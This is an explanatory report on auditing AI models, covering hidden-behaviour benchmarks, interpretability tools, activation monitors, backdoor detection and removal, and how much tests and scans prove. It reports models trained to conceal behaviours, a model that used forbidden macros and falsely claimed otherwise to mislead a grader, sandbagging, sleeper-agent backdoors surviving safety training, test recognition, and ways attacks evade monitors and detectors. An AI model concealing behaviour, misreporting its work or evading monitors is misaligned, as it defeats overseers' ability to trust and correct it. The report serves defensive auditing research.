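AuditBench, released in 2026, allows a larger comparison. It contains 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and to avoid admitting it. The behaviours include flattering users and quietly favouring Russia's interests. Sheshadri and colleagues tested an AI investigator with each of 13 sets of tools. The investigator made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour after each investigation, and succeeded if at least one was correct.

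The investigator succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary conversation alone. The best tool, at 58.0%, was still a black-box method. It used a second model to write many varied openings for the suspect model to continue as plain text, outside the usual chat format. Two similar tools reached 53.2% and 51.6%.

Internal tools raised the success rate on some models and lowered it on others. On the easiest group, which had learned the behaviour from documents and had weaker training against confession, five internal tools raised the rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. On models with stronger training against confession, they lowered it by more than 3 points. The least successful tool, which pushed the model's activations towards honesty, lowered the overall rate to 22.3%. Models altered in this way often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the investigator followed the false leads.

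Internal tools did better in some individual cases. For the models in the easiest group that were sceptical of AI regulation, conversation revealed the behaviour in 1 of 16 attempts, a sparse autoencoder in 8 and an activation oracle in 14, but two black-box tools revealed it in 15. For models that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers, no internal tool helped, while having the model write the user's messages revealed the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts.

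Part of the difficulty was using the evidence. In models that faked solutions to programming tests, the autoencoder found a feature for the input and output formats of programming competitions. That was a good clue, but the investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, kept asking general questions about code. Haiku 4.5 is a small model and newer ones are more capable, so a better investigator might get more from the same tools.

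Questioning can also be enough when a model doesn't hide its behaviour. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested five models, three of which they had trained to sabotage Anthropic's work. A researcher reading an automated auditor's transcripts classified all five correctly in under two hours, without looking at activations. The automated auditor alone caught only one saboteur, because its summaries left out the evidence in individual transcripts.

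Internal methods therefore don't generally beat questioning. They can beat simple conversation, and Karvonen and colleagues' oracles matched or beat the best black-box methods on two of three secret-keeping tasks. But on AuditBench, the broadest of these comparisons, systematic questioning was the better use of an investigator's time. An assessor with limited hours should probably start with systematic questioning and use internal tools where the answers seem incomplete or the model may be hiding something.

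### Internal evidence in pre-release audits

Anthropic used NLAs in its 2026 audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. NLA descriptions suggested that the model had classified the user as a native Russian speaker on very weak evidence. This led researchers to suspect that some training examples contained questions that had been translated into English and answers that had not. They searched the training data and found such examples.

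In the Mythos Preview audit, the model had to complete a programming task without using macros, which are shortcuts that generate code. It used one anyway and added a line stating that it had not. Its output didn't explain why, but the NLA descriptions referred to misleading whoever graded the task. In both audits, the descriptions also suggested that the models suspected a test more often than they said so in their output.

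The Russian case is the stronger evidence because researchers found the faulty data and could check it without the NLA. In the macro case, anyone who read the program could see the false line, and the NLA added only a possible motive. A possible motive is still useful to an investigation because a careless mistake and an attempt to fool a grader need different fixes.

### Activation rules at Black Hat

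NLAs are too slow to monitor a system continuously. GAVEL, which its researchers presented at the Black Hat USA security conference in 2026, is designed to do this. SC Media's *New AI security approach analyzes model internals* (2026) compares GAVEL to Snort and YARA, tools whose users share rules for recognising network attacks and malicious files.

GAVEL starts with small units called cognitive elements, such as making a threat, building trust or discussing payment methods. Researchers write short texts that express one element and ask the model to revise them while thinking about that element. They record the activations and train a small classifier to recognise all the elements. A rule then combines elements with "and", "or" and "not". The rule for phishing is met if the model is

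creating content AND (telling someone to click a link OR asking someone to provide something OR discussing personal information)

An operator can change a rule without retraining anything, and can see which elements and words set off an alarm. A single probe for "cybercrime" offers neither advantage. Companies can also share the texts and rules, because these do not depend on the model, but each company must train the classifier on its own model's activations.

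Rozenfeld and colleagues tested rules for nine kinds of misuse on Mistral-7B, a small open-weight model. Balanced accuracy, the mean of the detection rate and the share of harmless conversations correctly cleared, averaged 96%. Llama Guard 4, a filter that reads only text, scored 93%. The rules also worked in Spanish and Mandarin, although the training texts were in English. GAVEL added less than 1% to the running time.

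GPT-4 did as well as GAVEL when it was given the conversations and told what to look for. But when harmless chatter surrounded the misuse, GPT-4's detection rate fell to 12% in one category, while GAVEL's stayed above 85% in every category. GPT-4 is a very old model, and a current one's detection rate might not fall as much.

GAVEL raised almost no false alarms on conversations that resembled misuse, but it flagged 8.8% of ordinary conversations from one public collection and 0.8% from another. At the higher rate, a company with 10,000 harmless conversations a day would get 880 false alarms, which could make a few real attacks hard to find. The language model GPT-4.1 wrote both the training texts and the main test conversations, so detection may be worse on real misuse. Nobody has yet tested GAVEL against an attacker who tries to cause harm without activating the listed elements. GAVEL is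 still a research project, and a company that tries it should first measure false alarms on its own traffic.

### From an alarm to a conclusion

A probe that fires shows that an activation resembles the activations in one set of training examples. Several of the experiments show that this resemblance can be weak evidence that the model is deceiving, which is a claim about why the model acts as it does.

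In AISI's game, a grammatical habit triggered deception probes on a harmless model. The probes' scores were more reliable for Cedar, but in noughts and crosses they tended to indicate more deception when Cedar played correctly than when it deliberately blundered. In the 491 case, NLA descriptions mentioned deception only as the model wrote its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model had noticed the conflict with the tool, not that it had planned to mislead anyone.

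Changing a model's internal activity can provide evidence that a particular pattern affects behaviour. In one experiment, researchers asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number but told it in its instructions that even numbers would earn a reward, and it usually gave an even one. They then edited an NLA description, replacing "reward" with "penalty", and applied the corresponding change to the model's activations. The model gave odd numbers much more often than it did after a random change. This is evidence that its representation of the reward influenced the answer. But the original behaviour was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface. In a similar experiment with a rhyme, changing the planned word from "rabbit" to "mouse" worked only about half the time.

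Differences between the training examples and real use cause further errors. The deception probes were trained on simple statements, but the defenders applied them to programming and hacking tasks. To decide what counted as a high score, they compared each model's scores with its scores on a small set of harmless conversations. This made Maple look suspicious, but it no longer did when the researchers later used a larger and more varied set. The comparison can also miss deception, because a model's test scores will not stand out if its activations already look deceptive in the conversations used for comparison.

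A failure to find anything suspicious is even harder to interpret. Oak was underperforming, but its probe gave no useful signal. An NLA that explains 60% to 80% of the variance leaves 20% to 40% unexplained, and a dangerous plan might account for very little of the total. A describing model may also be unable to put some information into words, such as the trigger of a backdoor.

Defenders of these methods can accept all this and still argue that partial readings are useful, because an assessor rarely relies on a single piece of evidence. With the faulty Russian examples, for instance, the NLA didn't prove anything, but it helped researchers work out where to look. Anthropic recommends reading the descriptions for themes and confirming those themes by other means.

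The benefit of combining evidence can be large. Take a model that the assessor thinks is 10% likely to be sandbagging, and a detector that fires for 80% of sandbagging models and 20% of harmless ones. An alarm raises the probability to

0.1 × 0.8 / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2) ≈ 31%

A second alarm from an independent detector with the same error rates raises it to 64%. If neither detector triggers, it falls to about 0.7%.

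These figures are valid only if the assessor knows the error rates and the detectors fail for different reasons, and neither condition is safe to assume. Two probes trained on the same examples may both react to double negatives, in which case the second alarm adds almost no evidence. Error rates measured on models that researchers deliberately trained to misbehave may not apply to a model that learned on its own to conceal something. The defenders' argument is therefore much stronger for using an alarm as a reason to check further than for using the absence of an alarm as a reason to skip a check.

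If a probe fires while the payment agent reads a supplier's email, the company can hold the payment, rerun the task without the suspicious sentence, and see whether the decision changes. Even if the probe doesn't fire, a payment to a new account should need human confirmation.

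## Searching a finished model for backdoors

Suppose the company downloads the payment agent's model from a public site. The uploader's account name closely resembles a well-known developer's, and nobody knows who fine-tuned the model or on what data. Someone may have trained it to accept any change of bank details when an email contains a certain phrase. The assessor has the weights but not the training data, and must decide whether the model contains a backdoor without knowing the trigger or its effect.

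Trying phrases at random won't work. A vocabulary of 30,000 tokens allows 27 trillion three-token phrases, which would take more than 850 years to test at 1,000 a second. The two main alternatives are weight analysis, which looks for statistical traces that a backdoor leaves in the weights, and trigger inversion, which uses the model's responses to guide the search for a trigger.

### The TrojAI tests

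Much of the systematic evidence comes from TrojAI, a programme that IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, started in 2020. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) describe its results in the final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*. NIST and its partners produced 19,264 models for the programme, about half of them with backdoors, which TrojAI calls Trojans. The models ranged in size from simple networks that classified PDF files to language models with up to 9 billion parameters.

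In each round, research teams received labelled models for developing a detector. They packaged the detector as a self-contained program and sent it to NIST, which ran it without internet access on models the teams had never seen. This kept people from inspecting the test models by hand or learning what the triggers looked like. In many rounds, NIST held back a third set of models to check whether teams were tuning their detectors to the test set through repeated submissions.

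NIST planted most of the backdoors by altering some of the training data. In the first rounds, for example, it put a coloured polygon on pictures of one type of traffic sign and labelled them as another type. It also put the polygon on other types of sign and left their labels correct, so that the model would learn to react to the polygon only on the first type. Some triggers worked only in one part of the picture or in one colour.

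NIST first ranked the detectors by cross-entropy. If a detector gives a model a probability p of having a backdoor, its penalty is

−ln p if the model has one, and −ln(1 − p) if it does not

Always answering 50% gives a penalty of 0.69. Giving a clean model a 90% probability of having a backdoor raises the penalty to 2.3, and 99% raises it to 4.6. Teams could improve their scores by capping their probabilities, without getting better at telling the models apart. NIST later made AUC the main measure, which is the probability that a randomly chosen model with a backdoor gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

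The two measures can differ greatly. One detector in August 2020 had an AUC of 0.71 but a cross-entropy of 6.19, far worse than it would have scored by always answering 50%. But AUC doesn't show how high a score should be to count as an alarm, which an assessor with a single model to judge needs to know.

### Weight analysis

A typical weight analysis has four steps.

1. The researchers collect reference models, some clean and some with backdoors, preferably with the same design and task as the suspect model.
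2. They summarise each layer's weights with statistics such as the largest value, the mean and the spread. They often add the singular values, which measure how strongly the layer stretches its input in different directions.
3. They train a classifier to tell clean models from altered ones using these statistics.
4. They compute the same statistics for the suspect model and run the classifier on them.

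Analysing a suspect model's weights doesn't require running the model or knowing what its inputs mean. The analysis works only if planting a backdoor changes the weights in a recognisable way, and there is a clear reason to expect this for some backdoors. For example, a trigger may make an image classifier assign any picture to a class the attacker chose. The classifier's last layer has a row of weights for each class, and the row for the attacker's class has to respond to a much wider range of pictures than the others, so large positive weights tend to build up in it.

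A team from the University of California San Diego used this to look for backdoors with Dixon's Q-test, a standard test for a single outlier. They added up the weights in each row and calculated

Q = (distance from the most extreme sum to the next one) / (distance from the smallest sum to the largest)

If five rows have sums of 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 and 3.4, then Q is 2.1 / 2.4, or about 0.88, and the last class looks suspicious. The sums also vary naturally between network designs, so reference models still help in deciding how large Q must be to raise an alarm.

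Comparing individual weights between models is harder. The units in a network's hidden layers can be in any order without affecting the output, so weights at the same position in two models may not correspond. One solution is to sort each layer's weights by size before comparing them. For models trained from random starting points, this raised the AUC from 0.54 to 0.87 on one image task and from 0.44 to 0.90 on another. But sorting discards information about position, and it lowered the AUC for models that NIST had fine-tuned from existing ones, whose units were already in matching order.

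Detecting a backdoor is much easier if the assessor has the original model that the suspect one was fine-tuned from. The assessor can then subtract the original weights from the suspect model's weights and examine the changes for anything odd. The company could do this if its downloaded model is a modified version of a well-known open-weight model. It would still have to trust the original, and legitimate fine-tuning also changes the weights, so changes alone do not prove that there is a backdoor.

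### Trigger inversion

Trigger inversion starts from a suspected effect and searches for an input change that produces it. For an image classifier, the searcher takes clean pictures x₁ to x_N and a possible target class t, and looks for a patch that makes the model assign all of them to t. In a simple version, the search minimises

(1/N) Σᵢ L( f((1 − m) · xᵢ + m · p), t ) + λ Σ m

Here f is the model, p holds the patch's colours, and m is a mask with a number between 0 and 1 for each pixel. The original pixel stays where m is 0, and the patch replaces it where m is 1. L is small when the model outputs t, so the first term rewards patches that work on many pictures. The second term penalises large patches by adding up the mask's values, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. The searcher uses gradients to improve m and p step by step, then repeats the search for every other class.

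For almost any model, some patch will change the answer to a chosen class, because covering a whole picture with a stop sign makes most classifiers answer "stop sign". A small patch that does this is suspicious because a clean model normally needs much more of a stop sign before its answer changes. If the smallest patches for nine classes cover 300 to 400 pixels each and the patch for the tenth covers 25, the searcher has probably found a shortcut to that class. The next step is to put the small patch on new pictures and count how often the answer changes.

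Gradients can't be applied directly to text, because there is nothing halfway between the words "invoice" and "urgent". Several methods therefore search over mixtures of words. If eⱼ is the list of numbers that represents word j inside the model, the searcher inserts

e = Σⱼ qⱼ eⱼ

where the weights qⱼ are positive and add up to 1. A mixture is not a real word, so the search has to end with nearly all the weight on one word. Forcing this from the start tends to trap the search in poor solutions. DBS, a method from the Purdue University team, first allows broad mixtures and then gradually sharpens them.

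Trigger inversion can take a lot of computing time. Object detectors, which find several things in one picture, have so many combinations of objects and target classes that older scanners took about 50 hours per model on average. TrojAI allowed ten minutes per model, and the Purdue team cut the time to a few hundred seconds by dropping unpromising combinations early.

The search can also fail completely. Another TrojAI team developed an attack called GRASP, which changes how a model responds to inputs close to the trigger so that gradients no longer lead the search towards it. A search for small patches also misses triggers that alter the whole picture, such as a sepia filter.

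### Results by round

The table gives the highest AUC that Reese and colleagues report for each kind of method in selected rounds. A dash means their main results for that method don't include the round.

| Round | Weight analysis | Trigger inversion |
|---|---|---|
| Image classification, June 2020 | – | 0.91 |
| Sentiment of texts, March 2021 | – | 0.95 |
| Object detection, August 2022 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
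| Image classification, September 2022 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| Object detection, February 2023 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Navigation game, July 2023 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Android malware, November 2023 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Malware network traffic, early 2024 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Language models, April 2024 | – | 1.00 |

These are the best results from several teams, so a company that picks one detector in advance should expect to do worse. The trigger inversion score for the navigation game comes from a related method that measures how strongly each part of the agent's view affects its choices, without reconstructing a trigger. Lava had a strong repelling effect on a clean agent's choices but not on an altered agent's.

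Neither method was always better, and results changed between the two object detection rounds. The August 2022 round used two model designs and one dataset, which suited classifiers trained on reference models. The February 2023 round used more varied designs and data, and the score for weight analysis fell from 0.96 to 0.75, while trigger inversion still performed well.

Weight analysis also became less accurate as models grew, when the task and the type of trigger were held fixed. One likely reason is that a large network has many weights it hardly needs for its main task, so a backdoor can consist of many tiny changes instead of a few big ones. Another possible reason is that larger models produce more statistics, so a classifier needs more reference models to learn from. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations. The second would be almost as bad for an assessor as the first,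 since training hundreds of large reference models is extremely expensive.

### Detectors that learned the round

NIST tested whether detectors had learned to recognize backdoors in general or only those in one round. It ran detectors from three image classification rounds on models from all three. One team's detector did well on models from the third round but poorly on those from the second and fourth. Another team's later detectors worked better across rounds, but several detectors failed even on models from the rounds their teams had built them for.

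Some detectors also did much better on the models that teams had used for development than on unseen ones, which is a sign of overfitting. NIST had worried that repeated submissions would let teams overfit to the test set too, but in the examples that Reese and colleagues show, scores on the test set were not significantly better than scores on the models kept back.

Detectors were fairly robust to changes in model design and source data, but very sensitive to details such as the learning rate, the length of training and the characteristics of the trigger. Moving from images to text took the teams substantial new work, even when the basic idea stayed the same. Combining detectors from several teams worked better than combining one team's detectors, although the gain did not always carry over to the models that NIST had kept back.

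The company's assessor has a harder task than the TrojAI teams, who knew what kind of model to expect and that about half the models had backdoors. The assessor doesn't know whether there was an attacker or, if there was, how the attacker trained the model. Before relying on a detector, the assessor should plant several kinds of backdoor in copies of a similar model and check how many the detector finds.

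### Natural Trojans

A search sometimes finds a small patch that works on nearly every picture even though nobody has tampered with the model. For example, a classifier whose training pictures of cows nearly all included grass may have learned to answer "cow" for any picture with grass in it. Such accidental shortcuts, which Reese and colleagues call natural Trojans, caused many false alarms throughout the programme.

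One way to tell the two apart is to compare the patch with the ordinary differences between classes. Suppose two traffic signs differ only in the direction of an arrow. A patch that turns one sign into the other by redrawing the arrow uses a feature that distinguishes them, whereas a yellow dot in the corner with the same effect is much more suspicious. Ex-Ray, another of the Purdue team's methods, makes this comparison inside the network. It finds the smallest set of units whose activations, when swapped between pictures of the two signs, also swap the model's answers. It then checks whether the patch acts mainly through the same units. Adding Ex-Ray to the existing scanner ABS improved its accuracy by 17% to 41%.

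The distinction between a planted backdoor and a natural Trojan matters if the company wants to know whether someone sabotaged the model, but it matters less for security. A fraudster who discovers that the agent trusts any email with a certain footer can exploit this whether an attacker planted the weakness or the model picked it up from ordinary business emails. An assessor should therefore report a natural Trojan as a vulnerability and not dismiss it as a false alarm.

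### Scanners for language models

A scanner can try each of a classifier's classes as the attacker's target, but it can't try every reply a language model could write. The Purdue team's BAIT therefore searches for the planted reply instead of the trigger. Suppose a trigger makes the model write "Click this link for more information". The scanner gives the model ordinary prompts without the trigger and starts each reply with "Click". A clean model's continuation depends on the prompt. The altered model was trained on the planted sentence so often that it tends to continue with "this link for more information" whatever the prompt. BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as the start of the reply and looks for a continuation that stays highly probable across prompts.

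On 125 language models, BAIT had an average AUC of 0.98, compared with 0.61 for methods the team adapted from trigger inversion. It also ranked every model correctly in TrojAI's April 2024 round, but that test set had only 12 models, and their backdoors were unusually easy to find. NIST had trained the models to answer a fixed phrase with a fixed reply. For example, a model whose trigger was "mercury laboratory thermometer" would complete the phrase when given only "mercury".

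NIST then made the backdoors subtler. In a later set of models, the trigger made the model answer the question correctly and then advertise an invented product, in wording that varied between replies. Other researchers have used a whole subject, such as computer science, as a trigger. Reese and colleagues therefore call large language models an unsolved security problem despite the perfect score. Their conclusion is fair, since the score covers only one simple kind of backdoor.

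#### Microsoft's scanner

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), published in February, describes a scanner that does look for the trigger. It makes use of three tendencies that Microsoft observed in models with backdoors:

- They reveal the data used to plant the backdoor. When the scanner prompts a model with the special markers that normally structure a chat, the model often produces fragments of that data, sometimes including the trigger.
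- They process the trigger largely separately from the rest of the prompt. This leaves a recognisable pattern in the model's attention, the mechanism that determines how much each token affects the others. The output also becomes much more predictable, because the planted reply replaces many possible ones.
- They often react to incomplete triggers. If the trigger is the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars, the first few letters may be enough.

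The scanner collects text the model has memorised, picks out suspicious strings, scores each one for these signs and returns a ranked list of possible triggers. It needs the model's weights, but it doesn't need further training, gradients or knowledge of what the backdoor does.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that, for backdoors with a fixed output, the scanner flagged 36 of 41 altered models and none of 13 clean ones. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models. Microsoft says that backdoors with varied outputs, such as insecure code, are harder to reconstruct, and recommends the scanner as one defence among several.

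How much an approximate trigger helps seems to depend on the backdoor. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that even words different from the planted trigger could set off harmful replies, and that the trigger's position in the prompt hardly mattered. This makes a search easier because it doesn't have to find the exact phrase. But *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes two models whose backdoors were not set off by phrases close to the trigger. For a model with the "DEPLOYMENT" trigger, its method ranked phrases such as "you are now deployed" highest. For a model that reacted to lines from *Romeo and Juliet*, it pointed to role-play as an archaic character. None of these prompts set off the backdoors, so an assessor who only checked for bad behaviour would have cleared both models and missed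 the clue in the cluster of related phrases.

#### Watching for the backdoor in use

Recognising a backdoor while it is active may be easier than finding its trigger beforehand. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, linear probes detected, with an AUC above 0.99, when models with deliberately planted backdoors were about to misbehave. Some of these probes were trained on general examples that didn't contain the trigger.

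Such a probe can miss some backdoors. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studied an 8-billion-parameter model whose developers had planted a harmless trigger, a nine-token Latin phrase that makes the model switch from English to French. Language probes still classified the model's activations as English through most of the middle and later layers, even though it was about to write French. A defence that searched those layers for signs of French would have missed the switch. A probe for "about to approve a fraudulent payment" might fail in the same way.

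### Traits inherited from another model

A model can also acquire hidden behaviour without anyone planting it. Developers often train a "student" model on the outputs of a "teacher" model, and the student can pick up the teacher's preferences or habits even when the training data contains no mention of them. *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (Madl, June 2026) finds that whether an audit can detect such a trait depends on which part of the network carries it.

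In one set of experiments, the teacher model favoured a particular name, such as a company's, and Madl removed that name from what the student model was trained to reproduce. The student's probability of producing the name still rose to 0.40 on average, about 2,500 times its earlier level. The preference passed through words that the model represents similarly to the name. An auditor can detect this by comparing the finished student with the model it started from and listing the words that have become unusually likely. Adjusting the part of the output layer that links the name to those similar words then removes most of the effect.

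The result was much worse for sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users even when they are wrong. Madl removed the words that mark agreement or correction from the training signal, but the student still acquired about 63% of the teacher's effect. Sycophancy depended mainly on the network's inner layers and had no characteristic word to search for. None of Madl's four audits detected it, in two families of models.

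In a small artificial network, a check before training predicted almost perfectly which traits would transfer. But it required the teacher and the student's starting weights, and it did not become a reliable test for real language models. Madl concludes that for traits like sycophancy, controlling the teacher and the training process is more useful than inspecting the result. Madl's published tool for finding favoured words carries a warning that it is not a backdoor detector. A clean result from this tool would not rule out that the company's model had learned from an unknown teacher to be lenient with confident suppliers.

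### What the undetectability theorem covers

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that a malicious trainer can plant a backdoor in a classifier that no efficient test can detect from the classifier's answers. They also proved that, for some training methods, no efficient test can detect the backdoor even from the weights and training data. Both results depend on standard cryptographic assumptions that certain problems, such as forging a digital signature, are too hard for any efficient algorithm to solve.

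The theorem rules out a scanner that is guaranteed to find every backdoor. Many ordinary backdoors can still be detected, as the TrojAI and Microsoft results show. The theorem concerns what a skilled attacker can do and doesn't address how often attackers do it. The result for assessors who have the weights applies only to particular training methods. The attacker also has to control the training process, whereas someone who slips poisoned documents into a public dataset controls only part of the data.

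Kaneko (2026) examines this weaker kind of attacker in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, published in October. Suppose an attacker wants a model to react to any input that satisfies a secret rule, and can influence the training only by labelling examples according to that rule. If the attack works, the model has learned the rule from those examples, and a defender with as many labelled examples could recover it by running the same training process. The attacker therefore can't use this method to plant a rule that is too hard to learn from examples.

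Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the secret rule was easy, the attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction improved together with more examples. When the rule was based on a hard cryptographic problem, both stayed at chance.

The proof is of limited use for a first inspection because the defender needs examples of inputs that set off the backdoor, and the payment agent's assessor has none before an attack. After a fraud, the company's traces might contain some, and the assessor could then work out the general rule instead of blocking one phrase at a time. The proof also doesn't cover attackers who write a backdoor directly into the weights. Reese and colleagues describe one such method, BadEdit, which used only 15 examples and often made the trigger work nearly every time on two older language models.

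### Removing a backdoor without finding it

It may be possible to disable a backdoor that can't be detected. A company could attempt this on every model of unknown origin, without first establishing whether it has a backdoor. Reese and colleagues credit Goldwasser and colleagues with evidence that this approach could work, and TrojAI devoted several of its last rounds to it.

Some methods clean the input. Slightly blurring a picture, for example, can destroy a small, sharp-edged patch while leaving a traffic sign recognisable. Other methods change the model. Selective Amnesia first retrains the model on clean data with random labels, so that it loses both the backdoor and its ability to do its proper task. The method then retrains the model on that task with a small set of correctly labelled examples. None of these examples contains the trigger, so they do not teach the model the backdoor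 again.

TrojAI scored these methods by fidelity:

fidelity = (A − A′) / A × (C′ / C)

A and A′ are the shares of triggered inputs on which the attack works before and after treatment. C and C′ are the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs before and after treatment. If treatment cuts the attack's success rate from 95% to 5% and accuracy from 90% to 86%, fidelity is about 0.91. For a clean model, the first factor is set to 1, so fidelity falls only if treatment lowers accuracy.

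In the image round, the best method that Reese and colleagues describe scored at least 0.94, compared with 0.52 for simply deleting suspicious weights. The method corrected the model's activations as it ran, and was trained on other models with known backdoors. Language models were much harder. In a published snapshot of their leaderboard, the best fidelity was 0.52, and triggers still worked about 66% of the time after treatment.

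Ordinary safety training is no substitute for searching for backdoors. Anthropic's 2024 experiments with "sleeper agents", which Reese and colleagues summarise, found that planted behaviour could survive several standard kinds of safety training. Training a model on inputs designed to provoke bad behaviour sometimes taught it to recognise its trigger more precisely, which hid the backdoor better. More specialised training can be more effective. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites a method that disturbs a model's activations during training, which requires no knowledge of the trigger and improved removal in the models tested.

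Reese and colleagues conclude that completely removing a backdoor without harming normal performance remains an unsolved problem. Nobody can be certain that a treated model is clean, and treating a clean model may make it worse for no benefit. NIST had planted the triggers itself, so it could measure how often an attack still worked after treatment. An assessor who treats a model without finding a trigger can measure the loss of accuracy but not the reduction in risk.

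Removal therefore makes most sense for a model that would be very expensive to replace. The company can instead download another copy of its open-weight model from the original developer, check the signature and do its own fine-tuning. That would get rid of anything the unknown uploader added, but not a backdoor that was already in the original.

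## What tests, detector results and proofs are worth

Suppose the company downloads a fresh copy of its model from the original developer and runs 3,000 test invoices through the payment agent with no wrong payments. The assessor also scans the weights for backdoors and finds none. Both results are good news, but their value depends on who chose the invoices, how common backdoors are, and whether the model could distinguish the test from real use.

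### No failures in 3,000 tests

If the agent fails on a share p of invoices, and the tests are independent, the chance of n correct results in a row is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean run:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After 3,000 tests without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.1% with 95% confidence, so a million requests could still produce 1,000 failures. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take three million tests without a failure. If one of the 3,000 tests fails, the bound rises to about 0.16%.

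Tests are often less independent than they look. If the company generated its 3,000 invoices from 30 templates, and the agent treats all invoices from one template alike, the assessor effectively has 30 tests and a bound of about 10%. The checker can also overlook failures. Even if all 3,000 tests are independent, missing half of the failures doubles the bound from 0.1% to 0.2%.

The calculation also assumes that the test inputs come from the same source as the inputs in real use, which is false when an attacker chooses the inputs. Suppose the agent pays anyone whose email contains a certain odd phrase, which appears in one ordinary email in ten million. A test of 3,000 ordinary emails has a 0.03% chance of including the phrase, so it will almost certainly miss the problem. The bound is still correct, because the failure rate on ordinary email is far below 0.1%, but a fraudster who knows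 the phrase will put it in every email and succeed every time. Testing more ordinary emails would hardly help, because the phrase is so rare in them.

A company can instead sample attackers. If it hires 60 testers, gives each of them a day to steal money from a duplicate system, and none succeeds, the chance that another such tester would succeed in a day is at most about 5%, with 95% confidence. This figure is much more relevant to security, but it applies only to attackers with similar skills, tools and time. It doesn't cover a fraudster who works on the problem for a month or uses a technique that someone publishes next year.

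### What a backdoor scan adds

The value of a scan depends on how common backdoors are. Suppose one model in 1,000 has a backdoor, and a detector catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 5% of clean models. For a million models, the expected results are as follows.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| No backdoor | 49,950 | 949,050 | 999,000 |

Of the 50,850 flagged models, 900 (about 1.8%) have a backdoor. A flag raises the probability of a backdoor almost eighteenfold, so the assessor should investigate further, but the model is still very probably clean. A clean scan lowers the probability from 0.1% to about 0.01% (100 in 949,150).

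An attacker who knows the detector can adapt the backdoor to it. If the detector catches only 20% of adapted backdoors, it misses 800 of the 1,000, and a clean scan lowers the risk only to about 0.08%. Bayes' rule gives the general relationship:

odds after a clean scan = odds before × (1 − d) / (1 − f)

where d is the share of backdoored models that the detector catches and f is the share of clean ones that it wrongly flags. The multiplier is about 0.11 for the ordinary backdoor and 0.84 for the adapted one. If d falls to the level of f, the multiplier is 1 and the scan is worthless.

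Nobody has a reliable figure for what share of downloadable models contain backdoors, so the assessor should try several assumed rates. For a model whose uploader imitates a well-known developer's name, a 10% chance of a backdoor might be a reasonable assumption. In the TrojAI tests, about half the models had backdoors.

| Probability before the scan | After a flag | After a clean scan | After a clean scan, if any backdoor is adapted |
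|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.01% | 0.08% |
| 10% | 67% | 1.2% | 8.6% |
| 50% | 95% | 9.5% | 46% |

The same detector can therefore look excellent in a research programme and produce mostly false alarms at a company that scans every model it downloads. The table also shows that the company reduces its risk more by using a trustworthy source than by scanning models from a doubtful one. Even if the detector catches 90% of backdoors, the imitator's model is still more than ten times as likely to have a backdoor after a clean scan as an unscanned model from the group where one in 1,000 has one.

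### Test attacks and real attacks

The detection rate, d, has to come from tests on backdoors that researchers planted, which may differ from a real attacker's. Tests of monitors have the same problem. In *Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators*, Griffin, Makins and colleagues (2026) found in November that the miss rate of a retired OpenAI monitor depended on how they made the test attacks. The rate ranged from 0.2% with off-the-shelf prompts (Faisal, 2026, *UK Institute Finds AI Safety Monitors Missed Up to 23% of Attacks*) to 23% with edited transcripts.

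Test attacks can also contain giveaways. For example, an agent under test may write about its "side task" when the instructions that the monitor sees mention no such task. A monitor that reacts to this clue will do worse against an agent that misbehaves without being told to. Griffin and colleagues argue that a miss rate is evidence about real use only if there is a separate argument that the test attacks resemble real ones or are harder to catch. They consider such arguments an open problem.

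An assessor who is offered a monitor with a 0.5% miss rate should ask who made the test attacks and how hard they tried. The highest miss rate in a set of tests is a safer basis for planning than the lowest, but it isn't an upper limit, because someone may find a better attack.

### How researchers measure test recognition

An AI model may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently as a result. The ability to detect a test is called test recognition or evaluation awareness.

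Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, measure it by asking. They show a model a transcript, followed by up to five questions such as whether the conversation was part of an evaluation or real work. The transcript's score is the share of answers that point to an evaluation:

P(eval) = (1/K) × Σ vₖ

Here K is the number of questions, and vₖ is 1 if the model's answer to question k is "evaluation" and 0 otherwise. If four of five answers point to an evaluation, the score is 0.8. Li and colleagues use the AUC to measure how well these scores separate test transcripts from real ones. On 746 transcripts, the AUC of 12 models ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. Guessing would give 0.5. In each of the three commercial model families, the newest model did best. All of these models are now several generations old.

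The method affects the result. A fixed set of questions lowered some models' AUC by up to 0.08 compared with questions chosen for each model. Scores also depended on the source of the real transcripts. Every model rated conversations written by Claude Opus 4.5 the most realistic, and which model wrote a transcript accounted for 11.25% of the variation in scores. Some evaluators make tests more realistic by having the model under test rewrite the end of a real conversation. Li and colleagues found that the original writer's style still showed after the model had rewritten the last nine messages.

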